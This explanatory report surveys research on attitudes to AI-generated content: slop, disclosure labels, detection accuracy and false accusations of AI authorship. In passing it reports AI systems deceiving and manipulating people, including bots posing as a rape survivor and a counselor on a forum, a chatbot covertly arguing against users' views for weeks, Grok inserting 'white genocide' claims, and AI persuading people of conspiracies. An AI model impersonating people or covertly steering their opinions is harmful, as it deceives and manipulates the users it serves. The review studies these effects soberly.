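These commenters still worried about deception, though mostly on other people's behalf. "My mom would totally fall for this," one wrote, and another imagined someone removing the watermark and posting the clip elsewhere. They also suspected each other. "I'm convinced all of these comments are bots," wrote one person who had chosen to watch AI-generated videos. A viewer can enjoy an AI-generated cat video and still want its other viewers to be real people.

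Commenters also accused each other of stealing prompts, the written instructions that produce a video, and passing off the results as their own. So people who are happy to let AI make a video may still care whose idea it was.

Some commenters objected to fabricated videos of real people, including dead ones, for a reason that did not depend on deception. One wrote that it "feels wrong to make people say things they never said". Viewers can learn from an honest label that the words were never spoken, but labelling the video does not give the person shown any say in how they are used.

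Sora's users don't represent the general public well, since people who dislike AI-generated video are unlikely to join. The researchers also left out very short comments and any video with fewer than ten comments, and did not report how often each opinion came up.

### Fear of manipulation and measured effects

In spring 2025, the Vodafone Institute, a telecommunications company's think tank, surveyed 12,086 eligible voters in twelve European countries. Respondents saw AI as a major threat to elections and to trust in political institutions, according to heise online's *Europeans*. Misinformation also ranks high among worries about AI in other surveys. Whether people's fear is justified depends on what they expect AI to do.

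AI may write more believable lies than people do. *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026) tested this in 27 European countries. Participants saw eight short headlines about the war between Russia and Ukraine, four written by people and four by AI. Half were real news and half were fake. Participants judged whether each headline was true and said how willing they would be to share it.

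Participants found fake news less believable than real news and were less willing to share it, and whether a person or AI had written the headline made very little difference. Politis' *Can You Trust What You See Online?* reports that the 27,000 participants took nearly half of the AI-generated headlines for real news, a slightly higher share than for human-written ones. On this evidence, AI is little better than people at writing convincing fake headlines. It could still do harm by producing far more of them, which the experiment did not test. Short headlines are also a weak guide to how people respond to fabricated video or a stranger's account of being raped, and people may share things more carelessly when no researcher has just asked them whether those things are true.

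People also fear that companies will use popular chatbots to change their opinions without their noticing. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That attempt was too clumsy to stay hidden, but Velez and colleagues tried a subtler one with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used a specially built chatbot for their everyday questions.

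The participants used a chatbot normally for four weeks, and the researchers then randomly divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

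Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while one open conversation moved them by 0.49 points. The researchers also treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in an imaginary referendum. The open conversation shifted 21% of votes in the intended direction, compared with about 1% for the covert campaign, where the margin of error included zero.

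Covert persuasion failed partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. By the fifth week, only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered it. Those who did changed their minds only slightly, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

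The covert group was slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend or keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue harder or more often, but more users would probably notice.

Persuasion was easier in the experiment than it would normally be, because few Americans have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But the chatbot pursued only one topic, and the researchers told it to be discreet and did not train it specifically to persuade, which held it back. Velez and colleagues point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

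People have more reason to fear AI's persuasive power when they discuss a subject with it at length. In nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than the open conversation about basic income had. The journal Science has flagged the best-known paper in this field over problems with its methods and data analysis, but the researchers say a reanalysis gives much the same results, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

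The same ability can spread false beliefs, even among people who know they are talking to AI. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies in which AI argued for conspiracy theories and was openly identified as AI.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the US midterms. About one conversation in ten thousand included a request for advice on how to vote. Velez and colleagues use these figures to argue that chatbots get few chances to change votes.

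That argument doesn't apply to r/changemyview, where every poster invites others to argue. The Zurich accounts could make a full case to someone who wanted to hear it, while posing as a survivor or a counselor. According to the researchers, no member ever said they suspected that AI had written the comments. The Zurich figures exaggerate how much better AI did than humans, but the evidence still gives more reason to fear fake people on forums than subtle hints from an everyday chatbot.

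The objection to deception doesn't depend on any of these effects. Suppose a woman replied to the bot that posed as a rape survivor with an account of her own assault, which she had never told anyone about. Even if the bot changed none of her opinions, she would have good reason to feel wronged.

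## Low quality and volume: the complaint about slop

Many people who complain about AI-generated content are tired of scrolling past it, rather than worried that it will fool them. They use the word "slop" for content such as pictures of Jesus fused with a shrimp, which are obviously not photographs. The word can refer to the content's poor quality, its volume or the fact that a machine made it, and only the last of these is an authenticity objection.

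### From pig feed to word of the year

According to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025), "slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, then food waste, as in pig slop, and later rubbish in general. People applied it to bad reading matter long before computers. Language Log's *Ask LLOG* includes an 1897 book review that says Americans read either slop or whatever London approves of, and a 1920 comic poem about a man whose friends warn him to stop "reading slop".

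Online, "slop" was an insult for low-quality, interchangeable entertainment before it was applied to AI. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces it to a February 2010 post on the anonymous forum 4chan. Some people derive the modern slang from an antisemitic term for processed food that 4chan users coined in 2016. A contributor to Language Log doubts this, because the comparison with pig feed is so obvious that many writers probably thought of it independently. In *What is "slop," exactly?*, the journalist Max Read gives "Netflix slop" and "fantasyslop" (formulaic fantasy novels) as examples that need not involve AI.

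The AI sense of "slop" spread in early 2024. O'Toole (2024) found it in a Rolling Stone article from that January, as reported in *Word*. In May the programmer Simon Willison (2024) compared slop to spam in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*. Just as not all advertising is spam, in his view AI-generated content is slop only if it is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". One example was an AI-generated Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank among the sights.

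Dictionaries took up this sense of "slop" in 2025. Cambridge Dictionary's new definition covers internet content of very low quality, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence". Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its word of the year and defined it as low-quality digital content that people make with AI, usually in quantity. The American Dialect Society also chose the word, and Zimmer (2026) reports in *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* that the society meant low-quality, high-quantity content, "most typically" from generative AI. The society also recognized "slop" as an ending for new words about anything worthless and mass-produced.

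All three definitions require low quality, so a beautiful AI-generated picture doesn't count as slop under any of them. Cambridge and the Dialect Society treat AI as typical of slop but not essential to it, while Merriam-Webster's wording seems to require it. But Making Science Public (2026), a blog about language and science, notes that people now also use the word for any AI-generated content. Someone who calls a beautiful picture "AI slop" is objecting to its origin, even though the term sounds like a judgment of its quality.

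Willison defines slop by the sender's behavior. Willison's shorter version, in *41 posts tagged "slop"*, is "unrequested and unreviewed", which would cover even a well-written AI report that a manager forwards to the whole office without reading it. Read suggests that slop is whatever producers have made so easy to sell and consume that it has lost all character, and blames feeds and binge-watching more than any one technology. Read admits that this idea has a weakness, since everyone makes basically the same hammer and nobody minds.

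### Measuring slop in text

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tried to find out which features of a text lead people to call it slop. They asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define the term, and reduced the answers to seven problems:

- Relevance: the text wanders off the subject.
- Density: it uses many words to say little.
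- Factuality: it contains errors or invented claims.
- Bias: it is slanted, or lacks a point of view where it needs one.
- Structure: it repeats itself or follows a template.
- Coherence: it is badly organized.
- Tone: it is unnatural, wordy or needlessly complicated.

Three professional copy editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries. They first said whether each text struck them as slop, then highlighted passages with any of the seven problems. They often highlighted the same passages. In the news articles, 64% to 80% of the highlighted passages overlapped with another editor's, depending on the pair.

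However, the editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was -0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is much rarer than the other, and the editors called only about a third of the texts slop. But a second measure that allows for this reached only 0.21 for the best pair. Agreement was somewhat better on the news articles alone.

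All seven problems made an editor more likely to call a text slop, and irrelevance, low density and bad tone were the strongest predictors overall. Style and padding mattered most in news articles, while factual errors and poor structure mattered most in the short answers. So two editors can see the same faults in an article and still disagree about whether it is slop, because they differ on how many faults are too many or which ones matter. AI models did not help settle these disagreements. Given the same instructions, GPT-5 labeled 8% of texts as slop, while the editors labeled 34%.

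None of the seven problems concerns who wrote the text, and Shaib and colleagues illustrate them with a news article written by a human. This supports the view that "slop" names a set of defects, but the method made that result more likely because the guide given to the editors listed only faults they could find on the page. The editors had no way to mark that a machine had written an article, or that the same website had published five hundred others like it.

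### Complaints on Reddit

Li and Banks studied how people use the term "AI slop" when no researcher has asked them about it. They collected 516 posts and comments containing the term from six Reddit forums, posted between January 2023 and October 2025, and sorted them into four themes. A post could fit several themes, so the theme counts add up to more than 516.

| Theme | Posts and comments | What they were about |
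|---|---|---|
| Defects in the content | 305 | Distorted images (108), cruelty and other immoral scenes (92), stories that make no sense (63), falsehoods (39), machine origin (35) |
| Algorithms pushing it | 110 | Cluttered, repetitive feeds (43), worsening platforms (41), loss of control (30), suspicious likes and views (19) |
| Resistance | 103 | Blame for the people responsible (60), wider social risks (25), ways to avoid or fight slop (24) |
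| Entertainment | 80 | Enjoyment (68), nostalgia for the older internet (12) |

Only 35 of the 516, about 7%, objected to content because a machine had made it. One person liked the message of an AI-generated picture about accepting transgender children but wanted a human artist to redraw it. Another conceded that even "Elsagate", a wave of disturbing YouTube videos aimed at children, had more "artistry and effort" than AI slop.

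Far more people complained about faults that would be just as bad in a human-made cartoon, such as an exit sign that reads "expror" or a plot in which a character suddenly becomes rich for no reason. The 92 complaints about immoral scenes, many of them about cruelty to animals, aren't really about quality, since a beautifully drawn video of kittens in a blender would still upset people.

The 110 items about algorithms were directed at platforms. Some people had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times or erased a decade of viewing history but still saw the videos. Someone who finds one talking-cat video funny can still be furious after being shown dozens.

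Twenty-five items, about 5%, mentioned wider social risks, including job losses, harm to children and older people, wasted water and threats to human existence. Sixty-eight, nearly three times as many, expressed enjoyment. "This is the AI slop that I want," wrote one fan of the cat videos. Others denied that what they liked was slop, and one creator who combined AI with a lot of manual work asked why using AI should be "disqualifying by default".

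These proportions depend heavily on where and how Li and Banks looked. They chose forums that discuss slop or the platforms where it is common. One, r/aifails, is devoted to AI's mistakes, so distorted images were bound to come up often. Searching for the phrase "AI slop" also misses people who call a lovely AI painting "soulless", who are especially likely to be objecting to its origin. The 7% is therefore a poor guide to how many people in general mind that a machine made something.

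One researcher, who regularly watches AI-generated content, did most of the sorting. The other reviewed the themes, but the two did not sort the posts independently and compare results. Both expect some complaints, such as those about distorted images, to fade as the tools improve.

Li and Banks propose defining visual slop as AI-generated content that has built-in defects, that platforms' incentives help spread, and that audiences disagree about. Audience disagreement is a useful addition to the dictionary definitions. But because they searched only for "AI slop", their data can't show whether slop has to come from AI.

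### AI in advertising

Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* reports from the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey that 79% of Americans had seen ads in the past 30 days that looked AI-made. When asked about businesses using AI to create ads, 49% were negative, 19% were positive and 32% were neutral. People don't notice convincing AI-generated ads, so they may be judging the practice by its worst examples.

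Their answers also depended on what the AI did. With clear disclosure, 75% found it acceptable for employees to use AI for brainstorming and early drafts, and 53% accepted it for an ad's final text, images or video. But 62% said it was unacceptable to create people or voices with AI, even if the business disclosed it. Clumsy AI-generated faces might be part of the reason, but probably not all of it. Some respondents may have objected because an AI-generated woman smiling in a skincare ad seems to vouch for a cream she can't have used. Others may have been thinking of the model who lost a day's pay. Gallup's report doesn't include respondents' reasons, so we can't tell how much each of these explanations matters.

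Adults aged 18 to 29 were again the most critical, with 66% viewing AI in advertising negatively and 73% rejecting AI-generated people and voices. Democrats (59%) were more negative than Republicans (36%).

### What people watch and buy

People watch a lot of what others call slop. Li and Banks describe a one-minute AI-generated video that had 186.5 million views. In it, a poor ginger cat saves up for a ring, but his partner leaves him for a rich white cat with an oddly drawn third leg.

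*Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports that the video-editing company Kapwing analyzed 15,000 leading YouTube channels, the top 100 in each country, and found 278 that posted only AI-generated videos. Together these channels had more than 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, and Kapwing estimated that they could earn about $117 million a year. It also found that slop made up more than 20% of what YouTube's algorithm showed new viewers.

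If one in five videos that a newcomer sees is slop, many of the views come from people who didn't look for it, so views don't necessarily show approval. Some might also come from young children, bots or people who watch because they are appalled. But 221 million subscriptions are harder to explain that way, even if some are fake or come from people who follow several of these channels.

When people have to pay, however, AI-generated content can sell poorly. CGTrader is an online marketplace for 3D models used by architects, game designers and filmmakers. According to its *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026), AI-generated models made up about one in six uploads between June 2025 and May 2026, but only about 1.1% of revenue. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets'*, reports that they accounted for 2.6% of sales. Together, these shares imply that the average AI-generated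 model sold for a little over 40% of the average price for all models.

In CGTrader's survey of buyers, 5% had tried an AI-generated model and found it worked well, while 20% had found one inadequate. The company's chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, told Rogelberg that buyers want high quality and find it in human work "at least at this point". These buyers are objecting to defects, which better AI could remove.

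CGTrader's comparison probably exaggerates how far buyers avoid AI. The site began accepting AI-generated models only about a year before Rogelberg's report, whereas older human-made models have had years to collect ratings and regular customers. If the revenue figure covers the whole catalog of more than two million models, new uploads of any kind would compare poorly. CGTrader also depends on human designers and addressed its report to them, thanking them for "raising the bar". Mensley (2026) notes in *StAI Away* that 72% of those who buy models for 3D printing had never tried an AI-generated one, so they had no experience to judge by. Fabbaloo's *CGTrader Report Reveals 3D Model Marketplace Trends, AI Performance* suggests that sales may also be weak in future because people will generate their own models instead of buying them.

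Other markets don't all show the same pattern. Rogelberg cites a 2025 Stanford study in which people using an online art marketplace favored AI-generated images. In preliminary research on smartphone apps, the marketing professor Dennis Zhang estimated that AI coding tools had increased the number of new apps by about 160% by April 2026, while the number with more than ten reviews fell. The findings don't prove that AI caused this drop, which could also reflect inexperienced developers or too many apps for people to try.

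The difference between cats and 3D chairs may be due to how much trouble a mistake causes. A third leg on a cartoon cat doesn't harm the viewer and may even be part of the fun, while an architect has to spend an afternoon repairing a chair with a third arm.

### How platforms responded

Platforms helped create the supply of slop. Willison's blog cites reporting that many of the AI-generated images on Facebook came from people in countries such as India and the Philippines seeking the company's creator bonuses. Li and Banks note that TikTok also pays creators largely according to how widely their videos spread, and that YouTube has built Google's video generator into its short-video service.

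Small payments can support a lot of slop because AI makes it cheap to produce. If a video costs ten cents to generate and earns fifteen, someone who uploads ten thousand of them makes a $500 profit. A video that takes a person a day to make has to earn hundreds of times as much to be worth making.

YouTube has therefore concentrated on payment. It renamed its policy on repetitive videos in 2025 and tightened the rules in July 2026. According to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (2026), channels can no longer earn advertising money if they upload large numbers of three kinds of video: low-quality repetitive ones, emotionally manipulative ones, and ones in which AI-generated people discuss sensitive subjects. Only the third kind depends on AI, and Pal (2026), in *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps*, stresses that the rules don't ban AI.

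In December 2026 YouTube went further with music. Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026) reports that fully AI-generated tracks will no longer earn a share of subscription income, although they can still earn money from ads. YouTube said it wanted to reduce the spread of "low quality tracks generated by AI". It also said that subscribers' money "should benefit the people who make the music", as quoted in Hutchinson's *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (2026). This second reason is about musicians' income, which is closer to the worry about jobs. The rule itself depends only on whether a track is fully AI-generated, regardless of its quality.

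Li and Banks report that Spotify removed 75 million "spammy" tracks and that Pinterest gave users tools to filter out AI-generated images. The streaming service Tidal banned all AI music in November 2026. According to one of its vice presidents, Facebook treats AI-generated content the same as human content and uses its algorithm to determine who sees it.

### Good work in small amounts and poor work in bulk

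Suppose a composer spends a year making one superb AI-generated album and labels it honestly. The album is neither low quality nor mass-produced, so anyone who still objects must be objecting to its origin, as some people do with art. Conversely, a writer could turn out dozens of careless articles a day about back pain without using AI, and the articles would have everything else people dislike about slop.

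On this comparison, the parts of the complaint that aren't about origin apply equally to humans. But AI still matters as a cause, because it removes a limit on how much poor work one person can produce. If a 3D model store has 100 chairs and 20 are good, a buyer who looks at them in random order will find a good one after about five tries. If someone then uploads 900 bad chairs, it will take nearly fifty, even though the 20 good ones haven't changed. One user in the forum thread *Overrun by ai garbage* complained of this kind of problem after finding a batch of 907 models in an online store, none marked as AI-generated: "I think it spoils the search a little."

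Ratings and better search tools can undo much of the damage. CGTrader's top-rated models kept about 65% of the revenue from its main category even as supply grew 3.6 times faster than demand. But a flood hurts newcomers more than established sellers, because even a talented newcomer's first chair has no ratings, and buyers now have to find it among the 900.

If the 900 new chairs were all excellent, buyers would be better off and have little reason to complain. The designers of the first 20 might lose their income, but that is a worry about jobs. A small amount of poor work isn't much of a problem either. If an uncle posts one AI-generated picture of a lopsided birthday cake in the family chat, his relatives can smile and scroll past it.

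The strongest complaint is that people can't avoid large amounts of poor content. This complaint can be valid even if fans of the cat videos really do enjoy them. Li and Banks cite scholars who argue that slop meets a real demand for very specific content that humans can't or won't make in sufficient quantity. But platforms can meet that demand without showing the videos to someone who has clicked "not interested" three hundred times.

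A button that reliably hid unwanted videos would help that person more than a ban on AI. But a button that hid everything AI-generated would also hide the composer's album, and it would still let through the human-written articles about back pain.

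## Labels, disclosure and suspicion

A button that hides AI-generated content needs some way of identifying it. Without a label, people have to judge for themselves. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 76% of Americans in Pew's June 2025 survey said it was extremely or very important to them to be able to tell whether AI or people had made a picture, video or text. But 53% had little or no confidence that they could, and only 12% were extremely or very confident.

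Checking whether AI-generated information is true is a different skill from recognizing that AI generated it. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 US adults, only 20% said it was easy to check.

### How well people can tell

People have reason to doubt that they can recognize AI-generated content. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell it from human work. In 17 of the studies, with 2,285 participants, the researchers were not confident that people did better than guessing. In six, with 916 participants, the researchers were confident that people did better than guessing. The other seven reached no clear conclusion.

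AI-generated voices were the easiest to identify. People did clearly better than chance in all three results on voices, three of the seven on images and two of the 24 on text. Average accuracy was 58% on texts that readers use to judge the author's ability, such as application statements and academic papers.

These counts are a little too pessimistic because many of the studies were small, and Ramos treated the number of judges as the sample size even when each judge assessed many items. Two people who rated applications to a physical therapy program spotted 97% and 99% of the AI-generated statements, but two judges are too few to pass this test. Accuracy also depends on the tool and on what people expect. In one study, participants recognized 64% of AI-generated images overall but only 29% of those from one generator. In another, with 21 women, accuracy was 85% among those who knew beforehand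 that they might be talking to a chatbot and 52% among those who didn't.

People judging whether AI wrote a text often agree with each other and are still wrong, because they rely on the same misleading clues. According to Route Fifty's *People can only tell if AI wrote something 50% of the time* (2023), participants in one project took correct grammar, informal language and mentions of family as signs of a human writer. Ideas about grammar have since become less consistent. Dibia cites research in which people who write with AI every day identified AI-generated articles with high accuracy and treated flawless grammar as a sign of AI, while some Amazon reviewers blame AI for bad grammar.

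### The cost of being honest

When people can't tell whether something was made with AI, they want the writer or the platform to tell them. But as with AI-assisted writing, disclosing AI use can reduce their trust. Suppose a designer tells her client that she used AI to make a logo, while a competitor hides the same thing from his. She loses some of her client's trust, and he probably loses none. If other designers learn from this and stop disclosing, clients have more reason to suspect all of them, including those who draw every logo by hand.

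Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments on how people respond when someone discloses using AI. The university reports more than 5,000 participants, while Dibia reports more than 3,000. Trust fell in every experiment. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

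Trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had checked the result. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves. The drop was slightly smaller among participants with a positive view of technology, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025).

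Trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use, for example by running the work through a detector, so concealing it is risky. Suppose disclosure lowers the client's trust in the designer by 18% and exposure would lower it by 40% (a figure invented for this example). If *p* is the chance of exposure, hiding her AI use lowers trust by 40 × *p* percent on average, which is less than 18% as long as *p* is below 45%. A client who can barely tell AI work from human work would probably catch her less often than that.

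Schilke and Reimann suggest that employers could use detectors to enforce a disclosure rule, which would raise the chance of exposure. However, a detector that makes mistakes would also wrongly flag people who never used AI. The calculation also leaves out the designer's conscience, since she may think her client is entitled to know even if disclosure hurts her.

The researchers argue that people expect human effort in professional work, so using AI seems less legitimate, or less proper for the job. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up, Schilke and Reimann divide this into three concerns. Using AI may seem unusual, it may suggest that the person isn't committed to the work, and the result may not seem to reflect the person's own judgment and values. They call the third authenticity. In another experiment and its replication, disclosure lowered ratings on all three, and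 trust fell too.

Clients may think a designer who uses AI is lazy, or find her use of it unusual, but neither concern is about authenticity in the sense of whether the work reflects her own judgment. A client might also think she was lazy if she had passed the job to an intern. If using AI becomes normal, it will stop seeming unusual, but people may still suspect that the judgment behind the work is not hers.

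### Labels on news and policy articles

A label on an article may affect readers differently from a colleague's admission of using AI. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested a label on 3,861 British adults in mid-2024, using a probability sample, which most label experiments don't have. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it.

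The label slightly lowered the article's perceived accuracy, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, and readers' interest in basic income, by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no clear effect on their support for basic income or their concern about misinformation in general.

Familiarity with AI seemed to reduce the label's effect. Half the participants had first read a few sentences explaining what generative AI is and that news sites use it. The results imply that the label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by roughly 0.08 points in this group and 0.24 in the other. People know much more about AI now than they did in 2024, so a new experiment might find a smaller effect, unless they have also learned more reasons to distrust AI.

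In an experiment reported in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) found that a fuller explanation of AI use lowered readers' trust. They analyzed data from 34 people, who each read four short news articles in each of three sessions. In the first session, no article mentioned AI. In the other two, one group saw a single line about AI use above each article. The other group saw a paragraph listing what the AI had done, with a note that a human had reviewed the article and an address for reporting errors.

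| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the articles, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles only | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Sessions after which readers would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line disclosure lowered trust in the publisher slightly or not at all. The detailed one lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones, and fewer people wanted to subscribe, especially when AI had written most of the text. Still, 22 of the 34 participants said they preferred the detailed disclosure. Most of those who preferred the one-line disclosure suggested letting readers expand it for more information. In interviews, participants said they checked sources mainly out of interest in the topic, so the extra checking is not good evidence of distrust.

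Everyone in the experiment read the unlabeled articles first, so boredom or practice could explain some of the differences. The experiment was also small, and the overall drop in subscriptions could be due to chance. Prajod and colleagues excluded another six participants who missed or didn't read at least one disclosure, although they were instructed to read each one. People scrolling through the news on a phone probably miss far more disclosures.

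The reason given for using AI also affects how people react. Li and Lu (2026), in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, showed news images to 1,171 people. AI-generated images lowered trust in the news organization compared with real photographs, whatever the disclosure said. But people reacted better when the organization said it wanted to protect victims' privacy than when it said it wanted to save money.

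Labels can also change how people see unlabeled content. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with them. But the same people became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labeled AI-generated ones. They were using the label to judge whether a claim was true, when it only indicated where the image came from.

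The absence of a label is a poor guide to whether content is AI-generated. LeeYouk also cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which researchers uploaded test files containing standard signals that identified them as AI-generated. The platforms labeled only 61% of the files.

### When the penalty is small or absent

Readers who don't suspect AI have no reason to penalize the writer for using it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) compared human-written posts to AI-altered versions and found no difference in how trustworthy or transparent they seemed. Participants could barely tell the two apart, and when unsure, they assumed a human had written the post.

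Disclosure can increase trust when readers are already suspicious. In a study described in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), people read abstracts of research papers. Without a disclosure, they speculated about who had written the abstract instead of judging its quality. A disclosure ended the speculation and made the abstract seem more trustworthy. Readers found abstracts clearest when a human had written them and AI had edited them, and trusted them least when AI had written the whole text.

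This conflicts with Schilke and Reimann's results, in which admitting even to proofreading with AI lowered trust and earlier suspicion made no difference. The results may conflict because the two projects measured different things. A reader can accept a text and still think less of the person who produced it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment in which labeling creators as AI users did not change how much people trusted the text, but made the creators seem less qualified and less hardworking. That would also help explain why the label on the basic income article had such a small effect, since there was no named person for readers to think less of.

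Other results are mixed. A 2024 experiment cited in the LinkedIn study put AI labels on both AI-generated misinformation and human-written content, and found no significant effect on perceived accuracy or credibility. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports no penalty for text messages, although an earlier study it discusses found that people trusted emails less when they were told more AI was involved. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that disclosure in advertising has had both good and bad effects, and that the disclosure experiments it reviews used only American, Dutch and British participants.

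### The Replicant Effect

People's distrust of AI-written text may also depend on what they think everyone else is doing. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments with Airbnb host profiles. Humans had written all the profiles, but the researchers told some participants that AI had written them.

When participants believed AI had written every profile, they trusted the hosts about as much as when they believed humans had written them all. But when they thought the profiles were a mixture, they trusted hosts less if a profile was labeled as AI-written or if they suspected it was. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect, after the androids that pass for humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

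One explanation is that guests can infer something about a host from her use of AI only if other hosts don't use it. If every other host nearby wrote their own Airbnb profile, a guest might wonder why she didn't bother to write hers or whether she has something to hide. Nobody would blame her if Airbnb generated every profile automatically.

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reports that later studies found suspected or disclosed AI use also lowered trust in online chats, dating and email. These results support the general finding that people distrust writers they associate with AI, but not the more specific claim that they do so only when human and AI writing are mixed. The basic income experiment counts against a strict version of that claim, because the label lowered an article's perceived accuracy even though each participant read only one. However, readers may have been comparing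 the article with other news they had read, most of it written by people.

If the 2019 result still holds, the penalty should shrink as AI writing becomes universal. This fits the experiments on messages from companies, in which people minded AI less if they believed it wrote most marketing messages. For now, dating apps, bookshops and social media all contain a mixture of human and AI writing, the condition in which Airbnb hosts lost trust.

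When human and AI-generated work are mixed together, people who don't use AI can lose others' trust too. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* reports three experiments in which participants assessed writers for hire. When participants suspected a writer of using AI, they rated the writing lower and were less inclined to hire the person. A writer who has never used a chatbot could therefore lose work without learning why.

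### Accusations against human writers

Some Amazon reviewers allege that AI wrote the book they are reviewing. In a study published in September 2026, Dibia examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestsellers. An AI model flagged 38 of them (4.4%) as making this claim, although two did not. The flagged share was 35.1% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and below 6% in each of the other seven categories. The sample was mostly the negative reviews that shoppers had found most helpful, so 4.4% is not the share of all readers who suspected AI.

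At least two of the accusations were false, because the books came out years before ChatGPT. In 2024 a reviewer wrote that most of a 2018 book was "either AI generated" or something similar, and in 2025 another compared a 2019 book to text copied from ChatGPT. These reviewers seem to have used "AI" to mean dull or repetitive writing. Another reviewer called a security guide "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language". A person writing in a second language could receive the same complaint.

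Some accusations were better supported. One reviewer of a gardening book said that the author didn't exist and that the photographs showed the wrong plants. Eight books drew accusations from at least two reviewers each, and reviewers of four of these also cited concrete evidence, such as AI-generated pictures or an author they couldn't trace. Dibia considers this combination much stronger evidence than a lone complaint about style. But nobody has established who wrote most of the accused books, so the study can't show what share of the accusations were wrong.

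Readers were also more likely to blame AI for a book's faults if the book was about AI. Among reviews that strongly criticized a book as shallow, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% if it was about gardening, history or self-help. Readers of AI books may already be thinking about chatbots, or more of those books may really be AI-written. Either way, a human author is more likely to be accused of using AI after writing a shallow book about AI than after writing a shallow book about gardening.

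Accused books ranked about as high in sales as the others. But Dibia studied only bestsellers, so any book that an accusation had driven off the list would be missing from the data.

Teenagers can face the accusation from a teacher or from strangers online. *AI Is Turning Too Human*, also from September 2026, sorted 11,083 posts about AI on the Reddit forum r/teenagers into eight themes. The odds that a post was mainly about authenticity grew by 46% a year between January 2023 and July 2026, faster than for any other theme. At that rate, a theme that made up 5% of posts one year would make up about 7% the next. Many of these posts were about fake pictures, so the figure doesn't measure how often people falsely accused each other.

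One teenager described being accused of using AI because an essay contained an em dash, which many writers use in place of a comma or parentheses. An Amazon reviewer cited the same punctuation as evidence of AI use in a book. Another teenager spent hours writing an analysis for Reddit, received comments such as "holy ai", and asked, "How can I convince someone my writing is real?"

### A hundred books

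False accusations can outnumber correct ones even when readers are better than chance at spotting AI. Suppose that a shop sells 100 books, of which AI wrote 10 and people wrote 90. A reader judges every book and accuses each one that seems AI-written. Suppose also that the reader is equally accurate with both kinds of book, and call this accuracy *a*. The reader then correctly accuses 10 × *a* books and wrongly accuses 90 × (1 − *a*), so the share of accusations that are wrong is:

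90(1 − *a*) / [90(1 − *a*) + 10*a*]

In Ramos's review, accuracy averaged 58% for application statements and academic texts. At that rate, a reader judging a shop's 10 AI-written and 90 human-written books would, on average, catch 5.8 of the AI-written books but also wrongly flag 37.8 of the human-written ones. About 87% of the flags would be wrong.

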